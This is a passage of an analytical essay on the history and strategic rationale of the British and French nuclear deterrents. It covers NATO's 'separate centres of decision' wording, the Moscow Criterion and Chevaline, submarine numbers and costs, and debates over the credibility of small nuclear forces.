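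The idea was older than the memorandum. A biography published in 1971, three years before Ottawa, quoted Denis Healey explaining why the Labour government had kept the Polaris programme in 1964. He said that deterrence increased "enormously" if an alliance had more than one centre of decision for the first use of nuclear weapons. Since NATO's plans included first use, a Soviet attacker had to estimate which Western government might escalate. French strategists also argued that Moscow had to allow for escalation by a "third nuclear power".

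British officials needed an argument of this kind because the American arsenal could already attack every target that mattered. The United States could not, however, supply a second decision centre. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy whom Davis cites, wrote in 1980 that it had been difficult to find a distinctive contribution for a small European force. British defence papers had described the British force's contribution to NATO as "substantial" in 1956, "modest" in 1957 and "increasingly significant" in 1958, without settling what it was.

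The ministry made this claim for Britain alone, noting in a parenthesis that the French deterrent was not committed to the alliance. The Ottawa declaration, however, had praised both forces. The distinction makes sense if the question is whether a government would fight for its allies, because Britain had assigned its submarines to NATO and France had promised much less. It makes less sense if the aim is to make NATO's behaviour hard to predict. Soviet planners may have found a French president who stayed outside joint nuclear planning harder to predict than a British prime minister who took part in it.

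In January 1980 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, gave the House of Commons a fuller version. He argued that aggression in Europe might threaten Britain's survival more directly than America's, and that Soviet leaders would see a greater chance of nuclear use with two decision-makers than with one. The risk to them would be "inescapably higher and less calculable". Pym was claiming both that a second government can make retaliation more probable and that it can make the probability harder to estimate, but the second effect does not guarantee the first. Later that year, the Ministry of Defence used the same reasoning in its public case for buying Trident.

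The argument was awkward for NATO as a whole because a British force matters most when the United States refuses to act. Explaining its value meant admitting that the American guarantee might fail, and imagining an ally that fired after consultation had broken down, which joint planning existed to prevent. Davis thinks British officials preferred to ignore the problem, and he quotes Freedman's description of their response as "an embarrassed and resolute silence". The same embarrassment may explain why the Ottawa declaration gave no reason for its praise. The declaration also called American forces indispensable, and the allies could hardly go on to explain what would happen if Washington did not use them.

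### How NATO's wording changed

NATO repeated the endorsement for four decades before it gave the British reason for it. The table compares the main texts.

| Year | NATO text | British and French forces | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Ottawa declaration | "Capable of playing" a deterrent role of their own; strengthen the alliance's deterrence | None |
| 1991, 1999, 2010 | Strategic Concepts | Have a deterrent role of their own; contribute to the allies' deterrence and security | None |
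| 2016 | Warsaw communiqué | Essentially as in 2010 | Separate centres complicate adversaries' calculations |
| 2022 | Madrid Strategic Concept | Have a deterrent role of their own; contribute "significantly" to the alliance's security | As in 2016 |
| 2026 | Ankara declaration | Not mentioned | None |

A Strategic Concept is NATO's main statement of its purpose and military policy. In the one adopted in 1991, after the Warsaw Pact collapsed, NATO judged that the threat of a simultaneous, full-scale attack on all its European fronts had effectively gone. The allies still regarded Soviet military power as the most significant factor in the European balance, but they expected future dangers to come mainly from instability in central and eastern Europe. They nevertheless kept their praise for the British and French nuclear forces. Such statements can outlast the circumstances that produced them,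 because a government that wants to delete one has to explain why.

By 2014 even sympathetic observers were unsure how much having more than one centre mattered. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded that the second centre's future importance was "a matter for discussion". In November 2015 Davis called on the British government and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group to explain publicly how British weapons contributed to the alliance's deterrence.

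NATO leaders gave a short explanation eight months later in the *Warsaw Summit Communiqué* (2016), declaring that the separate centres of decision-making "contribute to deterrence by complicating the calculations of potential adversaries". Hoell calls this the complication effect and identifies the communiqué as the first NATO text to refer explicitly to separate centres. *Post-Warsaw Analysis*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports him, as it treats the sentence as an "interesting addition" to language that otherwise matched NATO documents of 2010 and 2012.

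The allies toughened other nuclear language at Warsaw in 2016. In 2010 they had called the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons "extremely remote". At Warsaw they added a warning that any nuclear attack on NATO would fundamentally change the nature of a conflict. *NATO as a Nuclear Alliance* (2017) describes the tougher statements as a response to Russian nuclear rhetoric and actions, which had become more threatening after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

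NATO adopted only part of the British argument. In the Warsaw sentence, it did not claim that retaliation becomes more likely or mention a weakening American guarantee, so Washington could sign it without admitting that it might hesitate. NATO also applied the reasoning to France, which the British ministry had left out in 1974.

The allies kept the sentence in the Madrid Strategic Concept of 2022, which Roberts quotes as a succinct summary of NATO's nuclear deterrent. NATO's web page on nuclear policy still had the same wording in May 2026. NATO leaders referred only to an "appropriate mix of nuclear, conventional, and missile defence capabilities" in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, and mentioned neither separate centres nor the British and French forces. The declaration is only six paragraphs long and also omits the usual statement that American strategic forces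 are the supreme guarantee of allied security, so its omission of the separate centres is weak evidence of a change in policy.

### What a communiqué can prove

NATO adopts such texts by consensus, so any member can block wording it opposes. Because Britain and France could have vetoed criticism of their own forces, its absence after 1974 is weak evidence of what other allies thought. The endorsement is more informative, because the United States did not have to agree to it. But a government can sign a statement because it believes it, wants something in return, or sees no point in objecting.

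Much of the American record fits the last of these motives. By 1974 Washington had no realistic way to remove either force, and refusing to acknowledge them would have prolonged a quarrel with Paris. Hoell himself writes that the United States became more favourable to the idea once Britain and France had demonstrated their nuclear competence. The endorsement was also selective. If additional centres strengthened deterrence in general, a West German or South Korean bomb might have done so too, yet successive American governments opposed both. They may have thought the dangers of further proliferation outweighed any gain in deterrence, but the endorsement would still be a judgement about two existing forces rather than a general rule about additional centres.

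The secret help to France is better evidence than American acceptance of the declaration that some American leaders saw military value in a second centre. The United States could accept the declaration by not objecting, whereas Nixon took a political risk with Congress by giving France technical advice. Kissinger had also defended allied nuclear forces in 1963, when he had no declaration to negotiate. The motives were still mixed, and American records from 1973 show Kissinger using the prospect of further help to win French cooperation while trying to give away as little as possible.

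Franklin Miller, a former White House official responsible for defence policy, gave two accounts of Britain's usefulness. In 2010 he recalled that during the Cold War the British and American governments had both believed two centres of decision complicated Soviet decision-making. In 2008 he had stressed a political benefit, saying it was useful for the United States to have "someone else in the dock" when other countries criticised nuclear weapons at disarmament talks. A government could value British weapons for that reason even if they had no effect on Moscow.

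The allies added the Warsaw sentence deliberately, so they were not just repeating old wording out of habit. It shows that in 2016, when they were trying to deter Russia, all of them were prepared to endorse the complication effect publicly. But that aim also limits the sentence's value as evidence, because NATO leaders had a reason to tell Russia that its calculations were complicated whether or not they believed it.

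## Cost and obsolescence: can a small force remain able to strike?

A British or French decision to fire matters to an attacker only if the weapons would reach their targets. McNamara predicted in 1962 that small national forces would fall behind a large opponent's countermeasures and that keeping up would be expensive. Britain is a better test of both predictions than France because it has released many of its planning papers from the 1960s and 1970s. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) quotes them at length. Ainslie was a disarmament campaigner, but his evidence is largely what officials wrote to one another in secret.

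### Why planners chose Moscow

In 1959 a government study group decided that British forces should be able to destroy 40 Soviet cities. Analysts calculated that this would take 44 one-megaton weapons and kill 38 million people. The group's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought the figure of 40 cities arbitrary and proposed ten. The air force considered ten too few, the Treasury favoured a low figure because it would cost less, and ministers settled on 15.

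In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for the British government, used a more systematic method, ranking Soviet cities by population, economic importance, and their role in government and military command. The committee judged that losing 20 major cities would be unacceptable to Soviet leaders, but that the certain loss of the five largest might be enough, because it would leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. Moscow came first in the ranking, and officials began to call the five-city standard the Moscow Criterion. At first, Polaris could comfortably meet this standard. In 1965 the Ministry of Defence expected one submarine to deliver 13 of its 16 missiles and destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities.

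In 1972 the Chiefs of Staff changed the reasoning behind the Moscow Criterion. They thought Moscow might be losing military importance, since Soviet leaders had built a command system meant to survive the city's destruction. But the Soviet Union had also built missile defences around Moscow, which the chiefs took as evidence of what its leaders valued most. They concluded that a force able to penetrate those defences could inflict unacceptable damage. Attacks on undefended targets might also be enough, but that would be hard to prove. The criterion now required a force that could reach Moscow, whatever else it could destroy.

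This reasoning tied the British requirement to Soviet defence spending, because every improvement to Moscow's defences raised the standard that Britain had to meet. Soviet leaders may also have defended Moscow because they commanded their forces from there, so the choice of site was weak evidence that they would tolerate losing Leningrad and Kiev.

### Missile defence and Chevaline

The Moscow system used interceptor missiles with large nuclear warheads that would explode above the atmosphere. X-rays from such an explosion can disable a warhead many kilometres away. Each British Polaris missile carried three warheads, which it released close together against a single target, so one interceptor might destroy all three.

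In June 1973 a British assessment put the probability that 12 warheads would get through at 45 per cent on the most pessimistic assumptions and 88 per cent on the most favourable. Soviet engineers were also extending their radar cover, which made the outlook worse. By 1975, only seven years after the first patrol, British officials had concluded that Polaris was no longer fully effective against the Moscow defences.

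The Royal Navy wanted to buy Poseidon, the American successor to Polaris. According to the defence blog post *The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (Thin Pinstriped Line, 2025), each Poseidon missile would have carried 13 warheads, giving a submarine 208. Mainly for political reasons, ministers chose instead to modify Polaris, in a project that became known as Chevaline.

Chevaline's designers hardened the warheads against radiation, so that an interceptor had to explode much closer to disable one. They also replaced one of the three warheads with equipment that included a small manoeuvring spacecraft, which could spread the remaining two far enough apart that a single explosion would not destroy both. The spacecraft also released decoys. In a vacuum, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so radar operators would have struggled to tell them apart until they re-entered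 the atmosphere. A full salvo would have sent several hundred objects towards Moscow, while a 1972 treaty, amended in 1974, limited the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors at one site.

The modified missile carried fewer warheads and had a shorter range, so submarines had to patrol a smaller area of sea. Studies began in 1967, and Chevaline entered service in 1982. The government kept the project secret until January 1980, when Francis Pym told the House of Commons that it would cost about £1 billion, roughly a tenth of a year's defence budget. Chevaline took about 15 years to develop and served for 14, until Britain retired Polaris in 1996.

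Until Chevaline was ready, Britain often could not meet its own standard. Ainslie reports that from 1976 to 1982 planners could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only with two submarines deployed, but Britain kept only one continuously on patrol. In March 1976 the Chief of the Defence Staff, Lord Carver, recommended either firing at Moscow from the Mediterranean or aiming at ten other cities. Three months later the ministry proposed that five of the ten would be enough. Michael Quinlan, the ministry's leading nuclear strategist, accepted leaving out Moscow only while Chevaline was being developed.

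### How much damage was enough?

The table shows how the standard changed, using figures that Ainslie quotes.

| Year | Source of the standard | What Britain should be able to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Study group; then ministers | 40 cities; then 15 |
| 1962 | Joint Intelligence Committee | 20 cities, or the five largest including Moscow |
| 1972 | Chiefs of Staff | Targets behind Moscow's missile defences |
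| 1976 | Ministry of Defence, for one submarine | Ten cities, then five, none of them Moscow |
| 1978 | Duff group | One of several target sets, with or without Moscow |
| 1978 | David Owen, foreign secretary | Enough to kill one million people |

Officials also changed what they meant by destroying a city. They aimed at "breakdown", the point at which a city stops functioning as a community. In the early 1970s they assumed this required severe damage to half the city's buildings and the deaths of half its people. By 1978 they had lowered both figures to 40 per cent.

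Some officials had already questioned whether Britain needed to threaten Moscow. Hermann Bondi, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested in 1971 that the threat of losing Riga or Odessa might be enough to deter an attack on Britain alone. A colleague asked whether he would want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force for a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. Bondi then raised his minimum to a severe threat against major cities, though not necessarily Moscow. But he held that a force meant to protect West Germany without American help had to be clearly effective against Moscow.

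In 1977 Owen and Denis Healey, by then chancellor, asked whether the Moscow Criterion was still valid. Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office led the resulting study, while Ronald Mason, Bondi's successor, led another on possible replacements for Polaris. Officials combined the two studies in the Duff-Mason report of December 1978.

Duff's group proposed two tests of unacceptable damage. Under the first, the expected destruction had to outweigh what the Soviet Union would gain by removing Britain from the international scene or taking its resources. Under the second, the destruction had to weaken the Soviet Union for a considerable period in its competition with the United States and China. Neither test required Britain to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning state.

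The group then described three options that it thought would deter:

1. Destroy Soviet command centres in and around Moscow, including underground bunkers.
2. Inflict breakdown on Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities.
3. Leave out Moscow, and either inflict breakdown on ten other cities or hit 30 targets with one warhead each.

Duff's group thought the first option was the most certain to deter and the third the least certain, but considered each of the three adequate. The first needed about twice as many warheads as either of the others. It would probably have killed at least as many people in Moscow as an attack on the city itself, because warheads must explode at ground level to destroy bunkers.

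Duff's first test includes the argument that Britain is a smaller prize and so needs a smaller threat. Owen stated it more directly, doubting that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for "the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone". Quinlan replied that the Soviet Union had lost over 20 million people in the Second World War, and that Britain needed options about ten times as destructive as the one million deaths Owen proposed. He also took the prize to be western Europe rather than Britain alone. In his memo, quoted in Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, he doubted that Soviet leaders would find it unthinkable to lose less than half of 1 per cent of their population to conquer western Europe.

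The disagreement affects whom a second decision centre can protect. An attack is deterred when the probability of retaliation (p) times the attacker's loss (L) exceeds the attacker's gain (G), so p must exceed G divided by L. Suppose, using invented values, that Soviet leaders value control of Britain at 10 units and control of western Europe at 100. If losing ten cities would cost them 1,000 units, the chance of retaliation must exceed 1 per cent to protect Britain and 10 per cent to protect western Europe. If Owen's smaller strike would cost them 200 units, those thresholds rise to 5 and 50 per cent. A threat large enough to protect Britain may therefore be too small to protect its allies, even if Britain were as willing to retaliate for them as for itself. NATO valued the British force for its contribution to the whole alliance, so the argument that a smaller threat can protect a smaller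 prize gives only limited support to NATO's view.

### Obsolete for what purpose?

Lowering the requirement is a legitimate answer to McNamara if the old one was too high. Interceptors around Moscow could not protect Leningrad or Kiev, and Polaris could still reach both. When Owen, Healey, Prime Minister James Callaghan and defence secretary Fred Mulley discussed the report in December 1978, they found all of Duff's options "unnecessarily exacting" and thought that being able to destroy fewer than ten cities, not including Moscow, might be enough. If they were right, Polaris had not become obsolete, and Britain may not have needed Chevaline.

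In June 1978 Sir Douglas Wass of the Treasury warned the cabinet secretary, Sir John Hunt, that Duff's findings seemed to call Chevaline into question. Callaghan postponed the ministerial review of the project and authorised another year's funding himself. Owen and Healey did not see Duff's report for about six months. The defence ministry argued that it could not hide a cancellation, and that openly abandoning Moscow as a target would damage the credibility of the whole force.

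The requirement also changed with the available weapons. It fell in 1976, when Polaris could no longer reliably reach Moscow, and rose after 1978, when American Trident missiles offered a way to attack bunkers. The navy had concluded in 1977, before Duff began his study, that Trident was the best replacement for Polaris. In 1979 Richard Mottram, a defence official, complained that his colleagues were "mesmerised" by the bunker option, and asked whether Polaris deterred, since it could not hit existing bunkers. Quinlan later acknowledged that planners had generally started from what a force could do and then considered whether that was enough.

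McNamara was therefore right to doubt that the force could meet the standard its own government had set. He was less right about deterrence, because a force that falls short of an ambitious standard can still threaten several cities. But the 1976 standard left Britain dependent on the American-Soviet treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. Without it, the Soviet Union could have tried to protect more cities. Britain was not a party to the treaty, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

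### The French route

France began in 1964 with Mirage IV bombers, which relied on tanker aircraft to reach many of their targets and had to fly through Soviet air defences. It added land-based missiles in 1971 and sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1972. Submarines became the core of the force, and from 1985 France fitted them with missiles that carried six warheads each, which gave Soviet defences more warheads to stop. France closed its missile silos in 1996 but kept nuclear-armed aircraft.

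French strategists argued openly that France had only to threaten more damage than conquering it was worth. This left them freer than the British to accept a modest force, though they still had to modernise it repeatedly.

France's self-sufficiency was expensive. Spending on nuclear weapons peaked in the late 1960s at roughly half of French spending on military equipment. The current military programme allots them some €54 billion for 2024 to 2030, about 13 per cent of its €413 billion total.

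### Why one submarine at sea needs four boats

A missile submarine spends much of its life unable to patrol. It periodically needs an overhaul that can take years. Between patrols it also needs repairs, supplies and crew training, so a second boat has to be ready to relieve the one at sea. A fleet of three can have one boat in overhaul, one on patrol and one preparing to replace it, but it needs a fourth to cover an accident or a delayed repair. The British government states in its *Successor submarine programme factsheet* that four submarines guarantee one on patrol at any time.

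Keeping two boats on continuous patrol requires two more to relieve them and a fifth to cover overhauls, again without any margin. This is why British planners argued repeatedly over a fifth submarine. The navy asked for one in 1964 so that the force could threaten 20 cities. It wanted five boats again in 1979, partly because Duff's bunker option would have required 27 or 28 Trident C4 missiles, the type then on offer, and one submarine carried only 16. A Treasury official replied that "the bigger the force, the larger the white elephant", and the government eventually built four.

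A small submarine force can quickly lose its spare capacity. HMS *Vanguard*'s overhaul began in 2015 and lasted about seven years, much longer than planned, leaving three boats to keep up the patrols. Some patrols have since lasted more than 200 days. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025) still records unbroken patrols since April 1969. The first of the new Dreadnought submarines is due in the early 2030s, and any further delay will mean more work for boats that entered service in the 1990s.

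### Russian defences and submarine detection in 2026

Russia is replacing the old Moscow system with the A-235, which is meant to destroy warheads by collision instead of a nuclear explosion. It also plans to deploy the S-500, a mobile system that can intercept missiles at lower altitudes. In *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, a Royal United Services Institute paper, Kaushal (2026) argues that these systems could again put British and French retaliation in doubt. He models a three-layer defence in which each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success.

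If each of three layers fires one interceptor at every warhead that reaches it, half survive each layer, and five of a British submarine's 40 or so warheads reach their targets. If each layer fires two, the expected number falls to 0.6, but the first layer alone would need 80 interceptors. The Spectator Australia (2026) reports that the older Moscow system has about 60 to 70 interceptors and that only one S-500 unit is believed to be operational. If only one layer fired, with one interceptor per warhead, 20 warheads would get through. These calculations assume that the defenders can distinguish warheads from decoys and that one interceptor's failure does not make another's more likely.

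Kaushal is mainly concerned about the next decade. He doubts that a modern Chevaline would work as well as the original, because the A-235 may be able to intercept missiles before they release their decoys, and newer radars may be better at identifying warheads. He proposes that European states acquire conventional missiles that could exhaust Moscow's interceptors or destroy its radars before a nuclear strike. He acknowledges that attacking the radars could provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. The missiles would also add to the cost. He cites an estimate of $40 million each for the American Dark Eagle, a comparable hypersonic missile. He is cautious about the present threat. According to RUSI's *Russia’s air defences could shoot down Britain’s nuclear missiles* (2026), he told the press that Russia would not necessarily stop every missile, but that too few might get through.

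Russian missile defences still don't cover St Petersburg, so Britain has the same choice as in 1976. It could accept the smaller-prize argument and aim at undefended cities, or insist on being able to strike Moscow and keep pace with the defences. British governments no longer say which standard they use. A witness before a UK parliamentary committee questioned whether the Moscow Criterion would still be sufficient if Britain had to deter two or more nuclear states at once.

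Detection is more dangerous for a fleet with only one boat at sea, because an enemy who finds that boat may be able to eliminate Britain's whole capacity to retaliate. In 1979 Pym cited improved Soviet submarine hunting as one reason for a fifth boat. The chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, doubted that the danger justified the expense, and no publicly known breakthrough has proved him wrong. Cheap underwater drones, seabed sensors and faster analysis of sonar data could change this. In April 2025 the *Sunday Times* reported that British forces had found Russian sensors in the seas around Britain, which officials suspected were there to track missile submarines. A sensor near a port might detect a boat as it leaves, but following it across the Atlantic for months is much harder.

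### More warheads and a larger bill

Britain and France have both responded to a more dangerous world by raising their warhead numbers. In 2021 Britain raised its ceiling to 260, abandoning a 2010 plan to reduce the stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s (Bowen and Chapman, *The UK, Nuclear Deterrence and a Changing World*, 2022). Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, linked the change to Russian investment in missile defence. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would also enlarge its arsenal, but he gave no number. More warheads make a missile defence easier to saturate, but they don't help if an enemy finds the submarine carrying them, unless the government also sends more boats to sea.

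Warheads are only part of the expense. The Ministry of Defence reported spending £10.9 billion on its nuclear enterprise in 2024/25, subject to audit. The official estimate for building the four Dreadnought submarines is £31 billion, with another £10 billion in reserve. In October 2025, defence minister Luke Pollard said in a written answer that the programme had used £3.37 billion of the reserve (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Submarines*, 2025). In July 2026 the government released £8.4 billion for the patrol force, including a new construction contract, but the ministry told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that this was not new money.

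Jeremy Pocklington, a senior defence official, told MPs in March 2026 that nuclear work would grow to 20 to 25 per cent of the defence budget, according to Salisbury CND's *Nukes 20-25% MoD Budget* (2026), a reposted press report. Full Fact's *How much does Trident cost?* put the share at 5 to 6 per cent in the decade after 2005, but that figure covers only Trident's running costs. The newer figure includes construction and attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons.

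Britain would still pay much of the current bill for a force half the size. It would need four boats to keep one at sea, along with a shipyard, a warhead laboratory and a secure base. This supports McNamara's charge that small forces are expensive, especially for what they can destroy. But he blamed rapid obsolescence, which explains the cost of Chevaline better than that of Dreadnought, which replaces submarines that will be more than 30 years old. In evidence to the UK Parliament, officials attributed the bill's recent growth to inflation, nuclear fuel production and AUKUS, a partnership with Australia and the United States to build attack submarines. Britain might well want those submarines even if it gave up its nuclear weapons.

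## Uncertainty: when a second doubtful threat adds to deterrence

A British submarine that can reach Soviet cities deters an attack only if Soviet leaders think the prime minister might order it to fire. McNamara doubted in 1962 that a small power would attack a large power's cities, because doing so would amount to suicide. Lord Gladwyn, a Liberal peer and former ambassador to Paris, illustrated this objection in a House of Lords debate in December 1979, recorded in UK Parliament's *Nuclear Deterrent Replacement Policy* (1979). He imagined Britain threatening to fire unless the Soviet Union halted an offensive in Europe. He argued that Soviet leaders would ignore the threat because British missiles would do only limited damage to the Soviet Union, while Soviet retaliation would end Britain's existence as a nation.

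Gladwyn accepted that the force could deter a nuclear attack on Britain itself. The suicide objection is weaker in that case, because a government whose cities have already been destroyed has little left to lose. Lord Kennet, a Labour supporter of the force, called this the "bee-sting" deterrent: the Soviet Union might obliterate Britain, but at least one submarine would survive to retaliate. British prime ministers prepare for this by writing sealed instructions, which a submarine commander opens if the government appears to have been destroyed. But a Soviet attack on West Germany might leave every British city standing, and a prime minister who fired in response would risk losing them.

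### Proportional deterrence and threats left to chance

Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, developed the best-known defence of small nuclear forces around 1960. His theory of proportional deterrence holds that a country needs to threaten only more damage than its conquest is worth, so a medium-sized state can deter a superpower with a modest arsenal. Gallois compared the attacker's loss with its gain, whereas McNamara's objection was about the probability of retaliation. When the prize is smaller, a lower probability of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but this does not show that a government would retaliate. Gallois thought that a nation fighting for its existence might well retaliate, and that no attacker could safely assume it would surrender instead.

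He was much less confident about alliances. He thought no government would accept its own destruction for another country, so a nuclear power could credibly protect only itself. If he was right, the French and British forces protected their own countries but did little for West Germany.

Proportional deterrence also leaves open what the damage should be proportional to. Gallois compared it with the value of the prize. Hoell cites the political scientist David Yost, who read French policy as requiring France to be able to kill as many Soviet citizens as the Soviet Union would kill in France. Purely as an illustration, Hoell calculates that if France applied this standard while also protecting Germany, it would need to be able to kill 152 million people, the combined population of the two countries. That is more than Russia's population, so France could not meet the standard with any number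 of warheads.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government may be unable to convince an opponent that it would deliberately destroy itself, but it can take steps that might lead to nuclear war without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. During a war in Germany, a government might put its forces on alert, disperse its weapons or use a few short-range ones. Any of these steps could lead a commander to misread the other side's intentions, or push leaders into decisions they had expected to avoid.

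Suppose a British government values the country's survival at 10,000 units and its freedom from Soviet domination at 1,000. It would not choose certain destruction to avoid domination. But a step with a 5 per cent risk of destruction has an expected loss of only 500 units, so it is worth taking if it has a better than even chance of stopping the Soviet advance. These invented values show how a government that would never choose certain destruction might still run a serious risk of nuclear war. A Soviet planner who understood this would assign British retaliation a low probability rather than zero.

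Schelling's reasoning applies best when a government can raise the risk gradually. In the 1980s Britain could do that, because it had air-dropped nuclear bombs and an army in Germany as well as its submarines. In 1998 it announced it would dismantle its last 50 bombs, and Davis reports that Trident took over their role, at least nominally. A prime minister now has fewer steps between putting forces on alert and launching a missile from the submarine on patrol.

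### The British paper of 1980

The Ministry of Defence's *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force* (Open Government Document 80/23, July 1980) explained why the government was buying Trident. It judged nuclear weapons mainly by whether they made war less likely, and called their effect on a war that had already begun "essentially secondary". At Ann Arbor, McNamara had instead started with how the alliance should fight a nuclear war, then objected to forces that might disrupt the plan.

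The ministry expressed great confidence in American resolve, but argued that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. It imagined a future Soviet leadership, perhaps very different from the one in power and under pressure from turmoil at home or abroad. Such leaders might conclude that they could impose their will on Europe by force without starting a strategic nuclear war with the United States. The argument required only that Moscow might misjudge Washington, so British officials could defend the force without the earlier embarrassment of saying that the American guarantee was weak.

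It is less clear why leaders who underestimated American resolve would judge British resolve correctly. The ministry repeated Pym's answer that aggression in Europe threatened Britain more directly than it threatened the United States. A Soviet leader who could not imagine Americans dying for Hamburg might find it easier to imagine the British fighting to keep the Soviet army from the Channel. But Britain's size and location made retaliating more dangerous for Britain than for the United States. According to Hoell, the Strath Report, a secret government study of 1955, suggested that ten hydrogen bombs could eliminate the country.

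The ministry concluded that the force had to be able to inflict terrible damage without American help. In a passage Hoell quotes, it said Soviet leaders had to believe that Britain could still inflict losses that outweighed the gains from aggression, even if the United States "would hold back" at a critical point. They would then have to regard the alliance as "a harder one to predict and a more dangerous one to assail".

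The ministry also thought that the size of the threat affected its credibility. If a force had only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage, Soviet leaders might infer that Britain had only a modest chance of having the resolve to use it. Michael Quinlan had made a similar point when he argued with David Owen over how much destruction was enough. In the memo reported by Defence IQ, he doubted that Soviet leaders would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" to inflict a fairly small strike.

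Quinlan's point does not answer the suicide objection. Once deterrence has failed, killing ten million people instead of one million would not save Britain from Soviet retaliation. A larger strike would make firing more rational only if it could stop the war, or if the prospect of it forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Building a powerful force may still persuade an opponent that a government takes the possibility of using it seriously, but Soviet leaders might not draw that inference about the government's character.

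The ministry's argument also includes Schelling's gradual risks. The ministry concluded that Britain could not act as a second centre with short-range weapons alone, because an aggressor with strategic missiles could overwhelm such a force without fearing a strategic reply, and would know that Britain understood this. It therefore wanted a government that used a short-range weapon to be able to continue "all the way to the strategic level". Britain could raise the risk with short-range weapons, and its submarines gave Moscow a reason not to raise it further in response.

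### Lord Carver's objection

In the Lords debate, Field Marshal Lord Carver, Chief of the Defence Staff until 1976, supported keeping a British warhead industry and wanted British forces to go on operating nuclear weapons for NATO. But he opposed spending billions of pounds on a force intended to attack the Soviet Union when the United States would not. He said that in 21 years of dealing with the subject he had never come across a realistic scenario in which it would be right or reasonable for a British government to launch such an attack.

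He went through the situations that supporters of the force usually described:

- Britain might fire so that Moscow would mistake its missiles for American ones and bring the United States into the war. Carver called this trigger strategy totally irresponsible.
- The Soviet Union might threaten a vital British interest that the allies would not defend. He could not think what that interest might be, and he pointed out that the risk to Britain would be total while the risk to the Soviet Union would be only partial.
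- War might already have begun in Europe, with Washington refusing to use nuclear weapons or to escalate further. He found this case the least invalid, but doubted that the other allies would support a British strike or that it would stop the Soviet advance.
- The United States might have abandoned Europe altogether. In that event he expected the alliance to collapse, because West Germany and the others would think it too dangerous to rely on Britain, with or without France.

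Carver then dismissed the idea of a "second point of decision". If Britain and the United States made the same choice, having two decision-makers would make no difference. If the Americans fired and the British did not, Moscow would hardly notice. The only other case was Britain firing alone, which he had already rejected as unreasonable.

Carver was right that a British force adds to deterrence almost entirely in cases where America does nothing. As Gladwyn also observed, British missiles could do little further damage to a country that American weapons had already devastated. But Carver was asking what a sensible prime minister would do once war had come. A Soviet leader deciding whether to start a war had to consider what an actual prime minister might do, including one who was frightened, badly informed, or convinced that a nuclear attack on Britain was coming anyway. Carver worried that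 having the force would put a prime minister under considerable pressure to use it. A Soviet planner could have drawn the same conclusion, which would have made the force a more effective deterrent but also more dangerous to own.

Carver also believed that keeping the risks of war high made war less likely. He applied this principle to NATO's nuclear weapons in general but not to an independent British decision. To be consistent, he had to hold that the risk added by a British decision was close to zero, or that it was not worth the money. His speech contains both arguments, and the financial one is easier to defend. He feared that the new missile would take the money needed to replace the army's Chieftain tanks and the air force's Jaguars and Harriers.

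Carver said he had never heard an authoritative allied figure officially welcome an independent British strategic force. This was wrong, or at least incomplete, because the allies had praised the British and French forces at Ottawa five years earlier. The Ministry of Defence cited that declaration against sceptics in 1980. Carver distinguished between welcoming Britain's presence "in the nuclear business", which spared the United States from being alone in it, and seeing military value in a British decision to fire.

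Admiral Lord Hill-Norton, who preceded Carver as Chief of the Defence Staff, disagreed with him in the same debate, saying that another strategic nuclear centre was of great importance. He said the force's size relative to the Soviet arsenal was irrelevant because its purpose was to deter a war, not to win a nuclear exchange. Neither man had evidence of how Soviet leaders judged British resolve.

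### Several governments with different thresholds

General André Beaufre, another French strategist, gave a fuller account of deterrence by several powers in *Deterrence and Strategy*, first published in French in 1964. Two nuclear powers that face each other for years may each learn what the other will tolerate. As they become more confident of avoiding a nuclear war, one of them may feel safer using conventional force against a third country. Beaufre thought that a nuclear-armed ally of one side, with different interests, could upset this understanding. Even if Moscow knew roughly how far it could push Washington, it would also have to work out how far it could push Paris.

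Unlike Gallois, Beaufre considered the alliance essential to the value of a small force. If the Soviet Union destroyed France in reply to a French strike, it would risk bringing the United States into the war. That risk might make Soviet leaders hesitate, so a French president would be less certain that firing meant national suicide and more likely to do it. Hoell writes that Beaufre and Guy Méry, a French chief of defence staff in the 1970s, believed French nuclear doctrine became credible only as part of a wider NATO front. French analysts acknowledged that deterrence of the strong by the weak might not work in a war between France and the Soviet Union alone.

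Under Beaufre's theory, the small force therefore depends partly on the guarantor whose hesitation it is supposed to make up for. The theory works well if an American president refuses to fire first but might still respond to the destruction of London or Paris, and badly if the United States has left Europe and Moscow expects it to stay out whatever happens. Carver objected to the theory in both situations, but his argument is much stronger in the second.

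Hoell describes the complication effect in similar terms. An attacker must account for another government with its own perception of the threat, tolerance of risk and timetable for deciding. He adds that the effect depends on the attacker's perception. If Moscow regards the British force as an appendage of the American one, or thinks that London would never act alone, the added deterrence shrinks or disappears.

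He also claims that a second centre can attack, without Washington's consent, the enemy forces or cities that matter most to its own region. In the 1950s, for example, Britain wanted its bombers to threaten the 40 Soviet air bases from which an attack could reach Britain fastest, while American planners had the whole Soviet bloc to consider. Destroying those bases first might have saved British lives even if the United States also joined the war.

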